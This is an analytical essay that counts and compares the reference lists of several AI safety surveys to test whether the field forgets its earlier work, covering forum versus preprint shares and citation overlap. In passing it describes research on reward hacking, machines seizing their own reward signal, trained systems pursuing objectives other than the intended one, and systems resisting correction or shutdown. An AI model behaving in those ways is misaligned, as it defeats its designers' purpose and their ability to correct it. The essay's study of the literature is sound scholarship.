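# What the reference lists of AI safety surveys show about which earlier work survived

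## The surveys, their reference lists and the claim that the field forgets

AI safety is research that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from harming people, whether through accidents with today's machine learning or through the loss of control over far more capable systems. Researchers publish this work in conference proceedings and journals, on preprint servers (which host papers before or without peer review), on web forums and on personal blogs. Over roughly the past decade, some of them have tried to bring it together in surveys, literature reviews, research agendas and, more recently, official reports. Each of these documents lists the earlier works it cites. Arranged by date, the lists give a rough record of which works researchers still cited years after they appeared.

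Some AI safety researchers complain that their field forgets its earlier work. They say researchers lose track of why their predecessors abandoned an idea and then work it out again under another name. If they are right, later surveys should still cover the subjects of early writings but stop citing the writings themselves. The reference lists may not settle the question, because a survey can cite or omit a work for several reasons.

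### Why the writing is scattered

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) used bibliographic databases to count the field's papers by topic. They noted that such databases miss a considerable amount of interesting work that never reaches a peer-reviewed outlet and appears at best as a preprint, and otherwise in blog posts and their comments. Some work is not published at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, had decided to keep most of its research private for security reasons.

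The peer-reviewed papers aren't concentrated in one journal either. The journals with the most technical papers in the count were general ones, such as *Expert Systems with Applications* (249 papers) and *IEEE Access* (237). Juric and colleagues found so few papers on AI policy that they saw no point in ranking the journals.

AI safety researchers have long published outside journals. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains. Its reference list includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), both files on MIRI's website, and several of his posts on the forum LessWrong. It also includes a post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming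 Bias and papers that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel put on his own site, as well as articles from the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

Researchers at universities and companies wrote informally too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of them had blogged about AI safety in 2015, and the group credited those posts with inspiring parts of the paper. On side effects, the damage a machine does on the way to its goal, they cited a 2012 informal discussion by Stuart Armstrong, "The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed". Their reference list gives its author, title and year, but not where it was published.

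A survey gives a piece like Armstrong's a numbered entry that a stranger can find. It can also connect the terms that different groups use for related problems. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) includes a chart linking the problems named in different organisations' research agendas. One of these problems is whether an AI system will cooperate when people try to correct a mistake in its design. MIRI's agenda called this "error-tolerant design", a paper by Nate Soares and others called it "corrigibility", and Everitt and colleagues connected both to DeepMind's work on safe interruptibility. A newcomer who searched for only one of those terms could easily miss work that used the other two.

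### What the main documents set out to include

By January 2020 there were many such documents. Juric and colleagues tabulated earlier surveys by subject, and their table has 45 reference numbers, eight of them for surveys of AI safety in general. Forum users also compile surveys. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 LessWrong post, lists six previous overviews, including personal maps by Neel Nanda and Andrew Critch and a yearly literature review by a writer called Larks. In 2023 a writer who signs as Gavin posted, with collaborators, a "shallow review" of research agendas in AI safety and alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

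The core lists are the bibliographies of four consolidating documents published far enough apart in time to compare: Amodei and colleagues (2016), Everitt and colleagues (2018), *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) and *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023). Later documents include *Foundational Challenges* by Anwar and colleagues (2024) and the International AI Safety Report (2026).

The authors of such documents had different readers in mind and chose their material in different ways.

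| Document | Date | Purpose | What the authors chose to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Yampolskiy | December 2014 online, 2015 in the journal | Map the proposals so far for responding to catastrophic risk from AGI | No claim to be exhaustive; work on machine ethics only where relevant, without papers too focused on narrow AI and without most work on military systems |
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | Pick out a few safety problems ready for experiments and review earlier work on them | No general rule; more review where more earlier work exists |
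| Everitt and colleagues | May 2018 | Provide an accessible, up-to-date collection of references on AGI safety | Literature relevant to the risks of AGI and their prevention |
| Juric and colleagues | 2020 | Measure how much research appears on each topic | Papers from 1985 to 2019 that matched a set of database searches |
| Gavin | 2023 | Index the agendas that people are working on now | Anything the writer had heard of with at least one person recently at work on it; no governance research |

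Only Juric and colleagues followed a rule that would let somebody else rebuild the collection. They adjusted their search queries until samples suggested that 90 per cent of the results were on topic, then printed the queries in an appendix. Close to 88 per cent of what they found were conference papers and journal articles, which leaves little room for blogs.

The other authors chose works by judgement, so it is hard to tell why a work is absent from their lists. Amodei and colleagues called the literature on safe exploration (how a learning system can try new actions without doing damage) sizable, and referred readers to two existing reviews instead of covering it at length. On systems that meet conditions unlike their training, they picked a few illustrative approaches, since a full review would have needed its own paper. A work may therefore be missing from their 170 entries because somebody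 else had already covered it. Everitt and colleagues introduced their review by pointing to the earlier survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy and offering more up-to-date references. An essay from 2005 may be missing from their 2018 list because readers could find it in that survey.

A missing entry in an index of current work is weak evidence that the work has stopped. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, a researcher pointed out that the previous year's edition had listed his work under "Social-instinct AGI" but the new one did not. He was still working on it, and linked to his plans for 2025. Someone replied that the section had been restored.

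Reference lists also change between versions of a survey. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, a LessWrong announcement of an earlier release of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, said the survey had more than 250 references and that many forum members had commented on drafts. The references in the journal version are numbered up to at least 313. In 2015 Sotala and Yampolskiy published a correction to parts of the list, which has 33 entries, all works by Goertzel, Hanson, Bill Hibbard or Yudkowsky. These four are among the early writers whose work may or may not have survived, so counting from the uncorrected list risks errors where they matter most.

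### The claim in its holders' words

Juric and colleagues made the claim in one sentence, writing that leaving ideas in preprints, blogs and comments "makes idea sharing harder and reinventing more likely". They gave no count of reinventions and could not have produced one from their data, because the databases they searched omit most blog posts. They listed bias from work outside peer-reviewed outlets among their study's limitations.

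The mechanism is plausible, though one can argue the other way. A blog post is free to read and quick to publish, so it may reach other researchers sooner than a journal article would. Later, however, someone who never followed the blog has no index in which to find it. If so, scattered publication would harm the field's memory of earlier work more than the exchange of ideas at the time. Juric and colleagues did not separate these two effects.

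Gavin's version is broader. The shallow review opens with the observation that existing maps of alignment research are mostly too old to guide anyone, and that the field has "nearly no ratchet". A ratchet lets a wheel turn forwards but stops it slipping back; in research it would be whatever stops the field from forgetting a result or a failure. Gavin adds that researchers have no common knowledge of what everyone is doing and why, what they have abandoned and why, which ideas have changed names, and how the pieces relate.

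Much of this concerns the present. Two teams that do not know of each other's current projects may duplicate work without either having forgotten anything. Only the abandoned and renamed ideas bear on memory. "Common knowledge" also requires more than that the information exists somewhere. Everitt and colleagues charted in 2018 which agendas overlapped under different labels, so at least some people knew. Gavin could accept that and still hold that most researchers do not know it, or cannot count on their colleagues to know it.

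The evidence in the review is one person's experience. When Gavin entered the field, people still called it "AGI safety", and in the next five years the live agendas "changed completely". Such turnover would make forgetting easy, but researchers can also drop an agenda for good reasons and remember both the agenda and the reasons. The review can also do little to fill the gap it describes, because its only criterion for including an agenda is that somebody has worked on it recently. Abandoned agendas come up in passing, as when Gavin mentions the "defunct" experiments of the research group Redwood in training models to be harmless. Gavin also warned that nobody had read all the material and that more than ten of the index's claims were probably inaccurate.

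Either statement could be true without the other. Researchers might keep poor records of abandoned work yet seldom repeat it, if they abandoned it because it was no longer relevant. They might also have good records but often repeat each other because few of them consult those records. A reference list is better evidence of how well researchers keep records than of how often they repeat work.

### Known, used and surviving

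An entry in a reference list is fairly good evidence that the authors knew a work existed. Only the text around the citation can show whether they used it, meaning that some argument, definition or method in their document rests on it. Whether the work's idea survived depends on later research, which may use the idea under a different name or without a citation.

A survey can list a work without having properly taken it into account, as Sotala and Yampolskiy's does with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), entry 3 in their reference list. They cite it on their first page, among 18 works, for the general point that AGI might be a risk on a catastrophic scale. They cite it again in a footnote, where they call it an important work in the field that introduces some further proposals. They say there that the book came out after they had written their paper and that the publication schedule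 left them no time to take it properly into account. Since Bostrom's further proposals did not shape the survey, the entry is not evidence of whether those proposals lasted.

The next two documents cite the same book but treat it differently. Amodei and colleagues cited it for the danger of giving a superintelligent agent the wrong objective, but argued that one need not invoke that scenario and that doing so can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". Yet two of their five problems, side effects and reward hacking (where a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose), come from giving a machine the wrong objective. Part of the idea therefore appears in their paper without the superintelligence, although the reference list does not show whether it reached them through Bostrom or through another writer they cite.

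Everitt and colleagues built directly on Bostrom's book. They took from it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and drew on its treatment of how hard it is to specify the right goals. A comparison of reference lists would count the book once in each of 2014, 2016 and 2018, even though the 2014 authors had no time to absorb it, the 2016 authors declined to rely on its central scenario, and the 2018 authors took part of their framework from it.

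A survey may cite an older paper only as history. Amodei and colleagues mention "The first law of robotics" by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni (1994) once, under related efforts rather than in the sections on their five problems. They describe it as a call, made more than 20 years earlier, to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans, and note that it deals mainly with classical planning, an older approach to AI.

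A survey can also rely heavily on a work that barely appears in its reference list. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that their discussion of agents that see their reward only part of the time drew heavily on an informal essay by one of them, and they gave its web address in a footnote. The essay has no entry of its own among the 170 in the list. The closest is a single entry for the whole of Paul Christiano's blog.

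## How much of each list is forum posts, blogs and preprints

Peer-reviewed papers are the largest group in all four core lists, and forum posts are among the smallest. The 2016 and 2021 lists have no entry that is recognisably a forum post. The 2018 list has two, about 1 per cent of its entries, and forum posts make up 5 per cent of a large sample from the 2023 list. Preprints account for 16 to 27 per cent. These figures depend on how one classifies works that appeared in more than one place, and a different classification can change the preprint share by more than the difference between lists.

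### The counting rule and the results

The counts below are original and were made by hand, because few have been published. Entries are classified by the place of publication printed in them. Peer-reviewed papers are from journals, conferences and workshops, though some workshops review less strictly than others. Preprints are papers with no venue given other than arXiv (the main preprint server in computer science) or a similar site, along with manuscripts submitted but not yet published. Forum posts are pieces on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the Alignment Forum, a curated site for alignment research. Blogs, web pages, press articles, talks and videos form one class. Book chapters count as books, and theses and laws count as reports. Entries with no venue form the last class.

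Amodei and colleagues list 170 works. The 22 May 2018 version of Everitt and colleagues' survey lists 210, and the 2021 list also has 210. *AI Alignment*, the 2023 survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues, has a longer bibliography, so its column is a sample of the 339 entries numbered 11 to 349, which run alphabetically from A to Jiang. That version's title page is dated 27 February 2024, but the bibliography includes preprints from April 2024, so somebody must have updated the list without changing the date.

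| Type of source | 2016 (170 entries) | 2018 (210 entries) | 2021 (210 entries) | 2023 (sample of 339) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | 89 (52%) | 92 (44%) | 96 (46%) | 205 (60%) |
| Preprint | 39 (23%) | 33 (16%) | 56 (27%) | 64 (19%) |
| Forum post | 0 | 2 (1%) | 0 | 17 (5%) |
| Blog, web page, press or talk | 9 (5%) | 41 (20%) | 10 (5%) | 29 (9%) |
| Book or chapter | 12 (7%) | 19 (9%) | 7 (3%) | 14 (4%) |
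| Report, thesis or law | 6 (4%) | 22 (10%) | 7 (3%) | 6 (2%) |
| No venue given | 15 (9%) | 1 (under 1%) | 34 (16%) | 4 (1%) |

The forum share of the whole list could be somewhat higher or lower than 5 per cent, because the sample is alphabetical rather than random. It includes work by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Evan Hubinger, who wrote or co-wrote 10 of its 17 forum posts. It leaves out Richard Ngo and Nate Soares, both of whom Ji and colleagues cite in their introduction.

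The 2018 list has by far the largest share of blogs and web pages, but many of the 41 are not blogs. Everitt and colleagues reviewed public policy as well as technical work, and for the policy part they cited newspaper articles and the websites of companies and official bodies. The category also includes essays by Christiano and by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which are much closer to forum posts. The least reliable part of the 2021 count is the 34 entries without a venue. Several are well-known books, such as Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan*, that the list formats as articles, so its true share of books is higher than 3 per cent.

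Preprints, forum posts and web sources together make up 28 per cent of the 2016 list, 36 per cent of the 2018 list, 31 per cent of the 2021 list and 32 per cent of the 2023 sample. These totals vary less than the shares of the individual source types. By this measure, the surveys cite work without a stated peer review at similar rates, and only a small part of that work comes from forums.

The 17 forum posts in the 2023 sample are a mixed group, and Ji and colleagues take some central ideas from them. They cite a 2022 post by Cotra for situational awareness (a system's knowledge of its own circumstances) and a 2019 post by Christiano for a concrete picture of how AI could lead to catastrophe. Three other posts discuss a proposal for having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Another announces a new debating feature on LessWrong, and its reference entry lists GPT-4 and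 Claude among its authors.

### Works that appeared in more than one place

Researchers often post a paper on arXiv and publish it at a conference later. Of the 39 preprints that Amodei and colleagues cited in June 2016, 36 are arXiv papers, 25 of them from 2015 or 2016. Many of these may not have been published anywhere else yet. The later core lists give conference venues for at least three of them, including "Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning" by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. Counting those three as peer-reviewed would lower the preprint share of the 2016 list from 23 to 21 per cent and raise the peer-reviewed share from 52 to 54. Tracing the rest would probably lower the preprint share further.

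Some authors cite the preprint even when a published version is available. In the 2021 list, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3, appears as an arXiv preprint. Ji and colleagues cite the same paper from the proceedings of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The 56 preprints in the 2021 list therefore include work that had already passed peer review. Amodei and colleagues cite a study of counterfactual reasoning by Léon Bottou and others twice, as a 2012 arXiv paper and as a 2013 journal article.

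Everitt and colleagues give more information than the others, because they print an arXiv number next to the venue for about 30 of their published works. The rule above counts these as published. Counting every work with an arXiv version as a preprint would raise the preprint share of the 2018 list from 16 per cent to roughly 30 per cent. The narrow count is better for questions about peer review, since it leaves out papers known to have passed it, while the wide count is better for questions about whether readers could get the work for free.

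Forum posts raise the same problem. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and four co-authors, is about the possibility that a trained system will itself pursue an objective that differs from the one its designers trained it on. It appeared both as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum and as a paper on arXiv. Ji and colleagues list it three times, twice as posts and once as the paper. Counting these entries as one work reduces the sample to 337. Forum posts then number 15 (4.5 per cent) if that work is classed as a preprint, or 16 (4.7 per cent) if it is classed as a forum post. Both shares are close to the 5.0 per cent in the list as printed.

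The decision determines whether the 2021 list shows any forum posts. The list cites only the arXiv version of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, so it shows none. This doesn't mean that nothing first discussed on a forum had reached the survey.

Essays also move between sites, which can change how they are classed. Everitt and colleagues (2018) cite Christiano's "Approval-directed agents" as a 2014 blog post, while Ji and colleagues (2023) cite an essay of the same name by Christiano as a 2022 Alignment Forum post. Anyone dating the idea from the later list would make it eight years too young. Cotra's "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" is a blog post in the 2018 list and has no venue in the 2023 list.

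The number of entries for a series of posts depends on how the compiler cites it. Ji and colleagues list the posts in Hubinger's series separately, but they cite Dan Hendrycks's series "Pragmatic AI Safety" once, with a link to the whole. Amodei and colleagues also cite Christiano's blog once, as a whole. One of the 17 forum posts announces a technical report by the Alignment Research Center and could fairly count as a report. Stuart Armstrong's informal piece of 2012, which has no venue in the 2016 list, is probably a LessWrong post. Counting it as one would bring that list's forum share to 0.6 per cent.

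The forum share is therefore small under any reasonable rule. The preprint share is much less certain, and a difference of a few points between two lists may only reflect differences in reference formatting.

### What there was to cite

A forum share of 5 per cent looks low compared with how much of the field's writing is on forums. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, tried to collect that writing in one dataset. They found 2,138 articles on the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers on arXiv, along with 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, 372 full-length manuscripts from outside arXiv, 23 books, and many newsletter summaries, transcripts and wiki entries. Their dataset has about three Alignment Forum articles for every arXiv paper, whereas the 2023 sample has nearly four preprints for every forum post, not counting peer-reviewed papers.

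Some of the gap has causes other than neglect of the forum. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018, after Everitt and colleagues had finished their review in May, so neither they nor Amodei and colleagues could have cited it. Both groups could have cited posts on LessWrong, which is older, but the rapid growth in writing on the subject came later. Kirchner and colleagues counted fewer than 20 articles a year across the Alignment Forum and arXiv in 2017 and more than 400 by 2022. Only the 2023 survey had close to that many to choose from.

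A forum post is also a smaller unit than a paper. Kirchner and colleagues describe the forum articles as shorter communications, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* is a single arXiv paper that corresponds to several posts. A survey author who cited the forum and arXiv equally, measured by ideas or pages, would therefore have fewer forum entries than one would expect from the three-to-one ratio.

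The ratio is doubtful because the arXiv part of the dataset was incomplete. Kirchner and colleagues started with someone else's 2020 collection of arXiv papers and extended it by hand. When they plotted the results, the number of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising, and they suspected that they had missed recent work. They therefore trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment papers in their collection from other arXiv papers that those alignment papers cited, ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section, and kept everything that scored above 75 per cent. Their table of sources lists 4,621 filtered articles from that section.

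With those included, arXiv has about five papers for every two posts on the Alignment Forum, which reverses the original ratio. The true ratio probably lies between the two. Given one alignment paper and one other paper, the classifier would rank the alignment paper higher about three times in four (a score of 0.75 on a standard measure of accuracy). That is useful for finding candidates, but it will also let in many machine learning papers that few people would call alignment research. Even so, the figure of 2,138 against 707 describes one stage of a collection and is not a reliable measure of the make-up of the field.

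Surveys also cite many works from outside the field. The 707 alignment papers on arXiv cited 1,679 other arXiv papers that Kirchner and colleagues did not class as alignment research. Ji and colleagues cite work on imitation learning, robot control and the statistics of ranking, most of it from conferences and journals. Each such entry lowers the share of forum posts in a list without replacing any of them. Leaving these entries out would give a fairer figure, but someone would have to decide which works in each list belong to AI safety.

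### Theory on the forum, experiments on arXiv

The Alignment Forum and arXiv carry different kinds of work, so a low forum share may affect some subjects more than others. Kirchner and colleagues used an algorithm to sort articles into five groups by the meaning of their titles and abstracts. They named each group based on its most prolific authors, then checked the names against the most common words. Three groups covered the foundations of alignment, the study of human values, and AI governance. Work in these was mainly theoretical and tended to appear on the Alignment Forum. The other two covered aligning agents, which act in an environment, and aligning tools such as language models. That work was more applied and tended to appear on arXiv.

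Foundations was the largest group, with 988 articles. Its most prolific authors after Armstrong were Scott Garrabrant, with 95 articles, and Abram Demski, with 94. The 2023 sample covers the part of the alphabet where both would appear, but Demski has no entry there as first author. Garrabrant has one, "Logical Induction", a 2016 arXiv paper about how a reasoner can hold sensible beliefs about mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved. He also co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Armstrong has two entries as first author, a forum post and a journal article about competition between AI developers.

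So a reader who learned the field from this survey would see little of what its most prolific theorists wrote. The survey's plan is a more likely reason for this than the fact that they wrote on a forum. Ji and colleagues organise their material around learning from feedback, coping with changed conditions, checking systems and governing them. Foundations is not one of these four areas, so they might have cited just as little of it if Demski and Garrabrant had published everything in journals. We can't tell from the reference list alone which explanation is right.

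The 2018 survey by Everitt and colleagues covers theory at length but hardly cites the forums for it. It cites 13 pieces from volumes titled *Artificial General Intelligence*, most of them conference proceedings, and five technical reports from MIRI. So before the Alignment Forum existed, theorists had more formal places to publish, and a survey could review their work without citing many forum posts. It would be much harder to write a similar review of theory from the years after 2018 without citing the forum.

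### Reviews that exclude sources in advance

The core lists could include any forum post their writers thought worth citing. Systematic reviews, such as the one by Juric and colleagues, are more restricted because they rely on set searches of chosen databases. They leave out anything outside those databases, however good it is.

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mainly peer-reviewed literature, on 1 November 2023. They looked for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and then narrowed the results with terms for the stages of a system's life, such as design and deployment. Removing duplicates left 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, a method called snowball sampling. They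 then dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow domain, which left 383.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's collection could include arXiv papers only if snowball sampling found them, and it could not include posts from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. They acknowledge these limits, call the forums central platforms for some communities, and write that a truly comprehensive analysis would examine them. They ask readers to interpret the findings with caution.

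The exclusion matters because they argue that AI safety is much broader than concern about human extinction and that it continues ordinary safety engineering. Their 383 papers support the first claim well. Showing that a field contains a wide range of work requires only enough examples of that work, and leaving out the forums doesn't remove any of them.

Claims about which topics dominate are less reliable. Of their eight types of risk, noise and outliers in data was the most common subject, and undesirable behaviour was the least common. Undesirable behaviour includes corrigibility, or whether a system will accept correction, which theorists have studied for years. If theory after 2018 appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, as Kirchner and colleagues found, a search of journal indexes would miss a lot of it. The search term "robust" may also have brought in many papers on noisy data.

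A collection built from the Alignment Forum has the opposite fault. Kirchner and colleagues would have missed much of the engineering research that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found, because its authors don't use the forum and may not describe their work as alignment. The count by Juric and colleagues has the same limits as the 2025 review. The absence of an early forum essay from a review of this type doesn't show whether anyone remembers it.

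### Whether forum authors should also post on arXiv

One remedy is for authors to put their forum work on arXiv as well. Researchers outside the forums could then find it in their usual searches and cite it in a form their colleagues recognise. For example, the 2021 list includes the arXiv version of *Risks from Learned Optimization* but none of the posts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's snowball sampling could also have picked up an influential arXiv paper, but not an equally influential forum post. Being on arXiv wouldn't have put a work into their main search, though, because that covered only the two indexes.

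The argument against is that the forum suits the way these researchers work. Kirchner and colleagues found that people in the field use many media to exchange ideas faster. They also found that forum articles usually had one author or a small team, while some arXiv papers had more than 60 authors, and they suggested that the forum's emphasis on speed discourages large collaborations. A single author can post a rough idea and get comments from people who know the subject. Turning it into a paper means restructuring it, adding references and explaining things that forum readers already know, which takes time the author could spend on the next idea. Work can also be cited without becoming a paper, since Ji and colleagues cited 17 forum posts by their web addresses.

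An arXiv version of a forum post adds little for colleagues who read the forum every week, but it could determine whether a newcomer or a researcher in a neighbouring field ever sees the work. Kirchner and colleagues say that the current spread of outlets makes the field hard for newcomers to navigate. That favours converting the few posts that contain a lasting result and leaving the rest on the forum.

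The reference lists give only weak evidence that turning forum posts into papers gets them cited more. "Logical Induction" is on arXiv, and both the 2018 and the 2023 authors cite it, while most of Garrabrant's other writing is missing from the 2023 sample. But authors tend to write up their best ideas as papers, so later researchers might have cited this one just as often if it had stayed on a forum.

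## How far the lists cite the same works

The three shorter core lists, from 2016, 2018 and 2021, together contain 551 different works, and only four appear in all three. Of the works that Amodei and colleagues cited in 2016, 13 per cent are in the 2018 list and 4 per cent in the 2021 list. Much of the difference seems to come from what each group chose to write about, so the low overlap is weaker support than it looks for the complaint that the field forgets. Some of the missing works were written by the same people who left them out, so they can't have been forgotten.

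### Measures of overlap

The Jaccard index is the number of works two lists share, divided by the number of different works in the two combined. Suppose one survey cites 100 works, another cites 400, and 40 are in both. Together they cite 460 different works, so the index is 40/460, or 8.7 per cent, even though two-fifths of the shorter list reappears in the longer one. If the longer list included every work in the shorter, the index would still be only 25 per cent, because the other 300 works count in the total.

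Containment is the share of an earlier list's works that appear again in a later list. If the shorter survey in the example came first, containment is 40 per cent. Containment is closer than the Jaccard index to what people mean by survival, but a very long later list will include many earlier works simply because of its length. The Jaccard index would stay low in that case, so it helps to report both.

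In 1963 M. M. Kessler called two papers bibliographically coupled if they cited the same work, and he used coupling to find papers on related subjects. By that reasoning, two surveys that share few references probably cover different subjects, so it makes sense to compare their subjects before concluding that the later authors forgot anything.

The corrected covered area measures overlap among more than two lists. Pieper and colleagues proposed it in 2014 for medical reviews, which may include the same studies, so that a reader who adds up their conclusions counts the same evidence more than once. The formula is (N − r)/(rc − r), where N is the total number of entries in the lists, r is the number of different works and c is the number of lists. The numerator is the number of repeat appearances, and the denominator is what that number would be if every list contained every work. Three lists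 with 450 entries and 400 different works give 50/800, or 6.25 per cent.

### What the three lists share

These counts, like the earlier ones, were made for this report by reading the lists by hand. A preprint and its published version count as one work, even if their dates differ. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), by Raji and Dobbe, also gives 170 papers for the 2016 list, but the list includes the study by Bottou and others twice, so it has only 169 different works. The other two lists have 210 each.

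| Lists compared | Shared works | Jaccard index | Containment of the earlier list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2018 | 22 | 6.2% | 13.0% |
| 2018 and 2021 | 13 | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 2016 and 2021 | 7 | 1.9% | 4.1% |

The corrected covered area, a measure of overlap, is 38/1,102, or 3.4 per cent, for the three lists together. The lists are similar enough in length that size differences explain little of this low overlap. If the 2018 list had cited every work on the 2016 list, the Jaccard index for the two would have been 80 per cent.

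A few pairs of entries could be counted as either the same work or different works. The 2016 list includes a 2014 paper by David Sculley and others on the hidden maintenance costs of machine learning, while the 2021 list has a 2015 paper by Sculley's group with a different title and much the same subject. The 2016 and 2021 lists both include a 1984 piece by Charles Goodhart, the economist after whom the rule that a measure stops working once people aim at it is named. The 2018 list has a 1975 piece by him instead. Counting each pair as one work would raise the shared counts to 23, 14 and 8, and the number of works in all three lists to five. No Jaccard index would rise by more than about a third of a percentage point.

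Four works appear in all three lists. All are recent, and Stuart Russell co-wrote three of them. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013), by Christian Szegedy and others, showed that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) is a research agenda by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. The other two are by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. In "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016), a machine is unsure what its goal is and learns it by interacting with a person. "The Off-Switch Game" applies that idea to shutdown. The machine treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better.

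The largest overlap is the 22 works that the 2016 and 2018 lists share. At least six of these are about artificial intelligence in general, including Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning and the 2016 paper on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Their appearance in both lists doesn't show that AI safety researchers remember earlier AI safety research, so at most 16 of the shared works can be evidence of that.

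### How much new work explains

A 2021 survey can cite papers that did not exist in 2016, and these lower the Jaccard index regardless of how much earlier work the survey cites. More than half of the entries in the 2021 list (112) date from 2019 or later, so the 2018 survey could not have cited them.

One can allow for this by counting only the works in the later list that existed, or may have existed, when the earlier survey was written. Of the 114 works in the 2018 list that date from 2016 or before, 22 (19 per cent) are in the 2016 list. Of the 61 works in the 2021 list that date from 2016 or before, 7 (11 per cent) are in the 2016 list. Of the 98 works in the 2021 list that date from 2018 or before, 13 (13 per cent) are in the 2018 list. These counts leave out *Concrete Problems*, which could not cite itself, and include "The Off-Switch Game", which the later lists date to 2017 although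 *Concrete Problems* cited a version of it. The percentages are slightly too low because some of the works came out later in the same year as the earlier survey.

Without the correction, the three shares would be 10, 3 and 6 per cent, so growth in the literature explains a good part of the low overlap. But more than four-fifths of the older works in each later list are still absent from the earlier lists.

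Growth affects containment less directly, because new papers can lower it only by crowding out old ones. Every work in the 2016 list was still available in 2021, so the 4 per cent containment can't be due to works that did not exist yet.

### Differences in scope and audience

Amodei and colleagues grouped some of their references by research community, which allows a rough test of whether the works cited again depend on subject matter. They cite 11 works from what they call the futurist community, meaning academics and non-profits worried about the long-term effects of AI, especially superintelligence. Five of the 11 (45 per cent) are also in the 2018 list, compared with 13 per cent of the 2016 list as a whole, but none are in the 2021 list.

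They cite another 23 works on privacy, fairness, security, misuse, transparency and economic policy. None of these is in the 2018 list, but two are in the 2021 list: a paper on training neural networks without exposing personal data and an open letter on autonomous weapons. Three more works, on formally verifying aircraft and traffic control, are in neither list.

The pattern fits the later authors' aims. Everitt and colleagues wrote about artificial general intelligence, so they kept nearly half of the futurist references and dropped the rest. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, is about machine learning systems and the institutions around them. Its list includes works that few other AI surveys are likely to cite, such as papers on cigarette advertising and the causes of deforestation, a report on chromium in American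 tap water, and the sayings of the Roman writer Publius Syrus.

The groups are small, and someone who knew only one subject would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't rule out ignorance of neighbouring subjects. The complaint about forgetting, however, is that researchers lose track of earlier work on their own problems.

One group of missing references comes closer to the sort of gap Gavin complained about. Amodei and colleagues asked how a system can stay reliable on inputs unlike its training data, and they were hopeful about counterfactual reasoning, the study of what would have happened if the world had been different. They cited nine works on it, going back to 1923, and said much remained to be done before the methods could handle complex data. The 2021 survey also discusses reliability under unusual conditions, but it cites none of the nine. Much of what it cites is newer experimental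 work, such as tests of how well image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures. The older approach may have seemed unpromising, or the citations may just follow where the experiments had gone. A researcher who wanted to know whether anyone had tried counterfactual reasoning, and what came of it, would not learn it from the 2021 list.

The two surveys differ in both subject and readership, so their reference lists can't show how much either one affected what was cited. Everitt and colleagues hoped to help new researchers enter AGI safety and to give traditional AI researchers an overview, while the 2021 authors addressed the machine learning community and urged it to build a culture of safety. A survey for machine learning researchers might leave out philosophical essays simply because those readers have less patience for them. A better comparison would use two surveys of the same problems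 written for different readers.

### Space

Page limits are a weaker explanation for these lists than for most. The conference version of the review by Everitt and colleagues is nine pages long, which must have forced some hard choices, but the list counted here comes from the preprint, where no editor imposed a limit. The 2016 and 2021 lists also come from preprints.

Amodei and colleagues said that a thorough overview of related problems such as privacy and fairness was beyond the scope of their document, and they gave a few references for each. Two authors who each pick three papers from a literature of several hundred will usually pick different ones, even if both know it well. This probably lowers the overlap most for large neighbouring fields, where a survey needs only an example or two, and least for small topics such as getting a machine to accept shutdown, where there were few papers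 to choose from. Two of the four works that appear in all three lists come from small topics of this kind.

### Authors who left out their own work

Of the possible explanations for an omission, ignorance of the earlier work would matter most for the claim about forgetting, but it can be ruled out in some cases because researchers left out their own work. Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both the 2016 and the 2021 documents. The 2016 list has five entries with one of them as first author, including the 2015 essay by Steinhardt that helped to inspire the paper, but none of the five is in the 2021 list. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues also cited Everitt and Hutter's "Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning", which is about machines that seize control of their own reward signal. Everitt and Hutter did not cite it in their own review two years later, although they discussed machines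 that corrupt their rewards.

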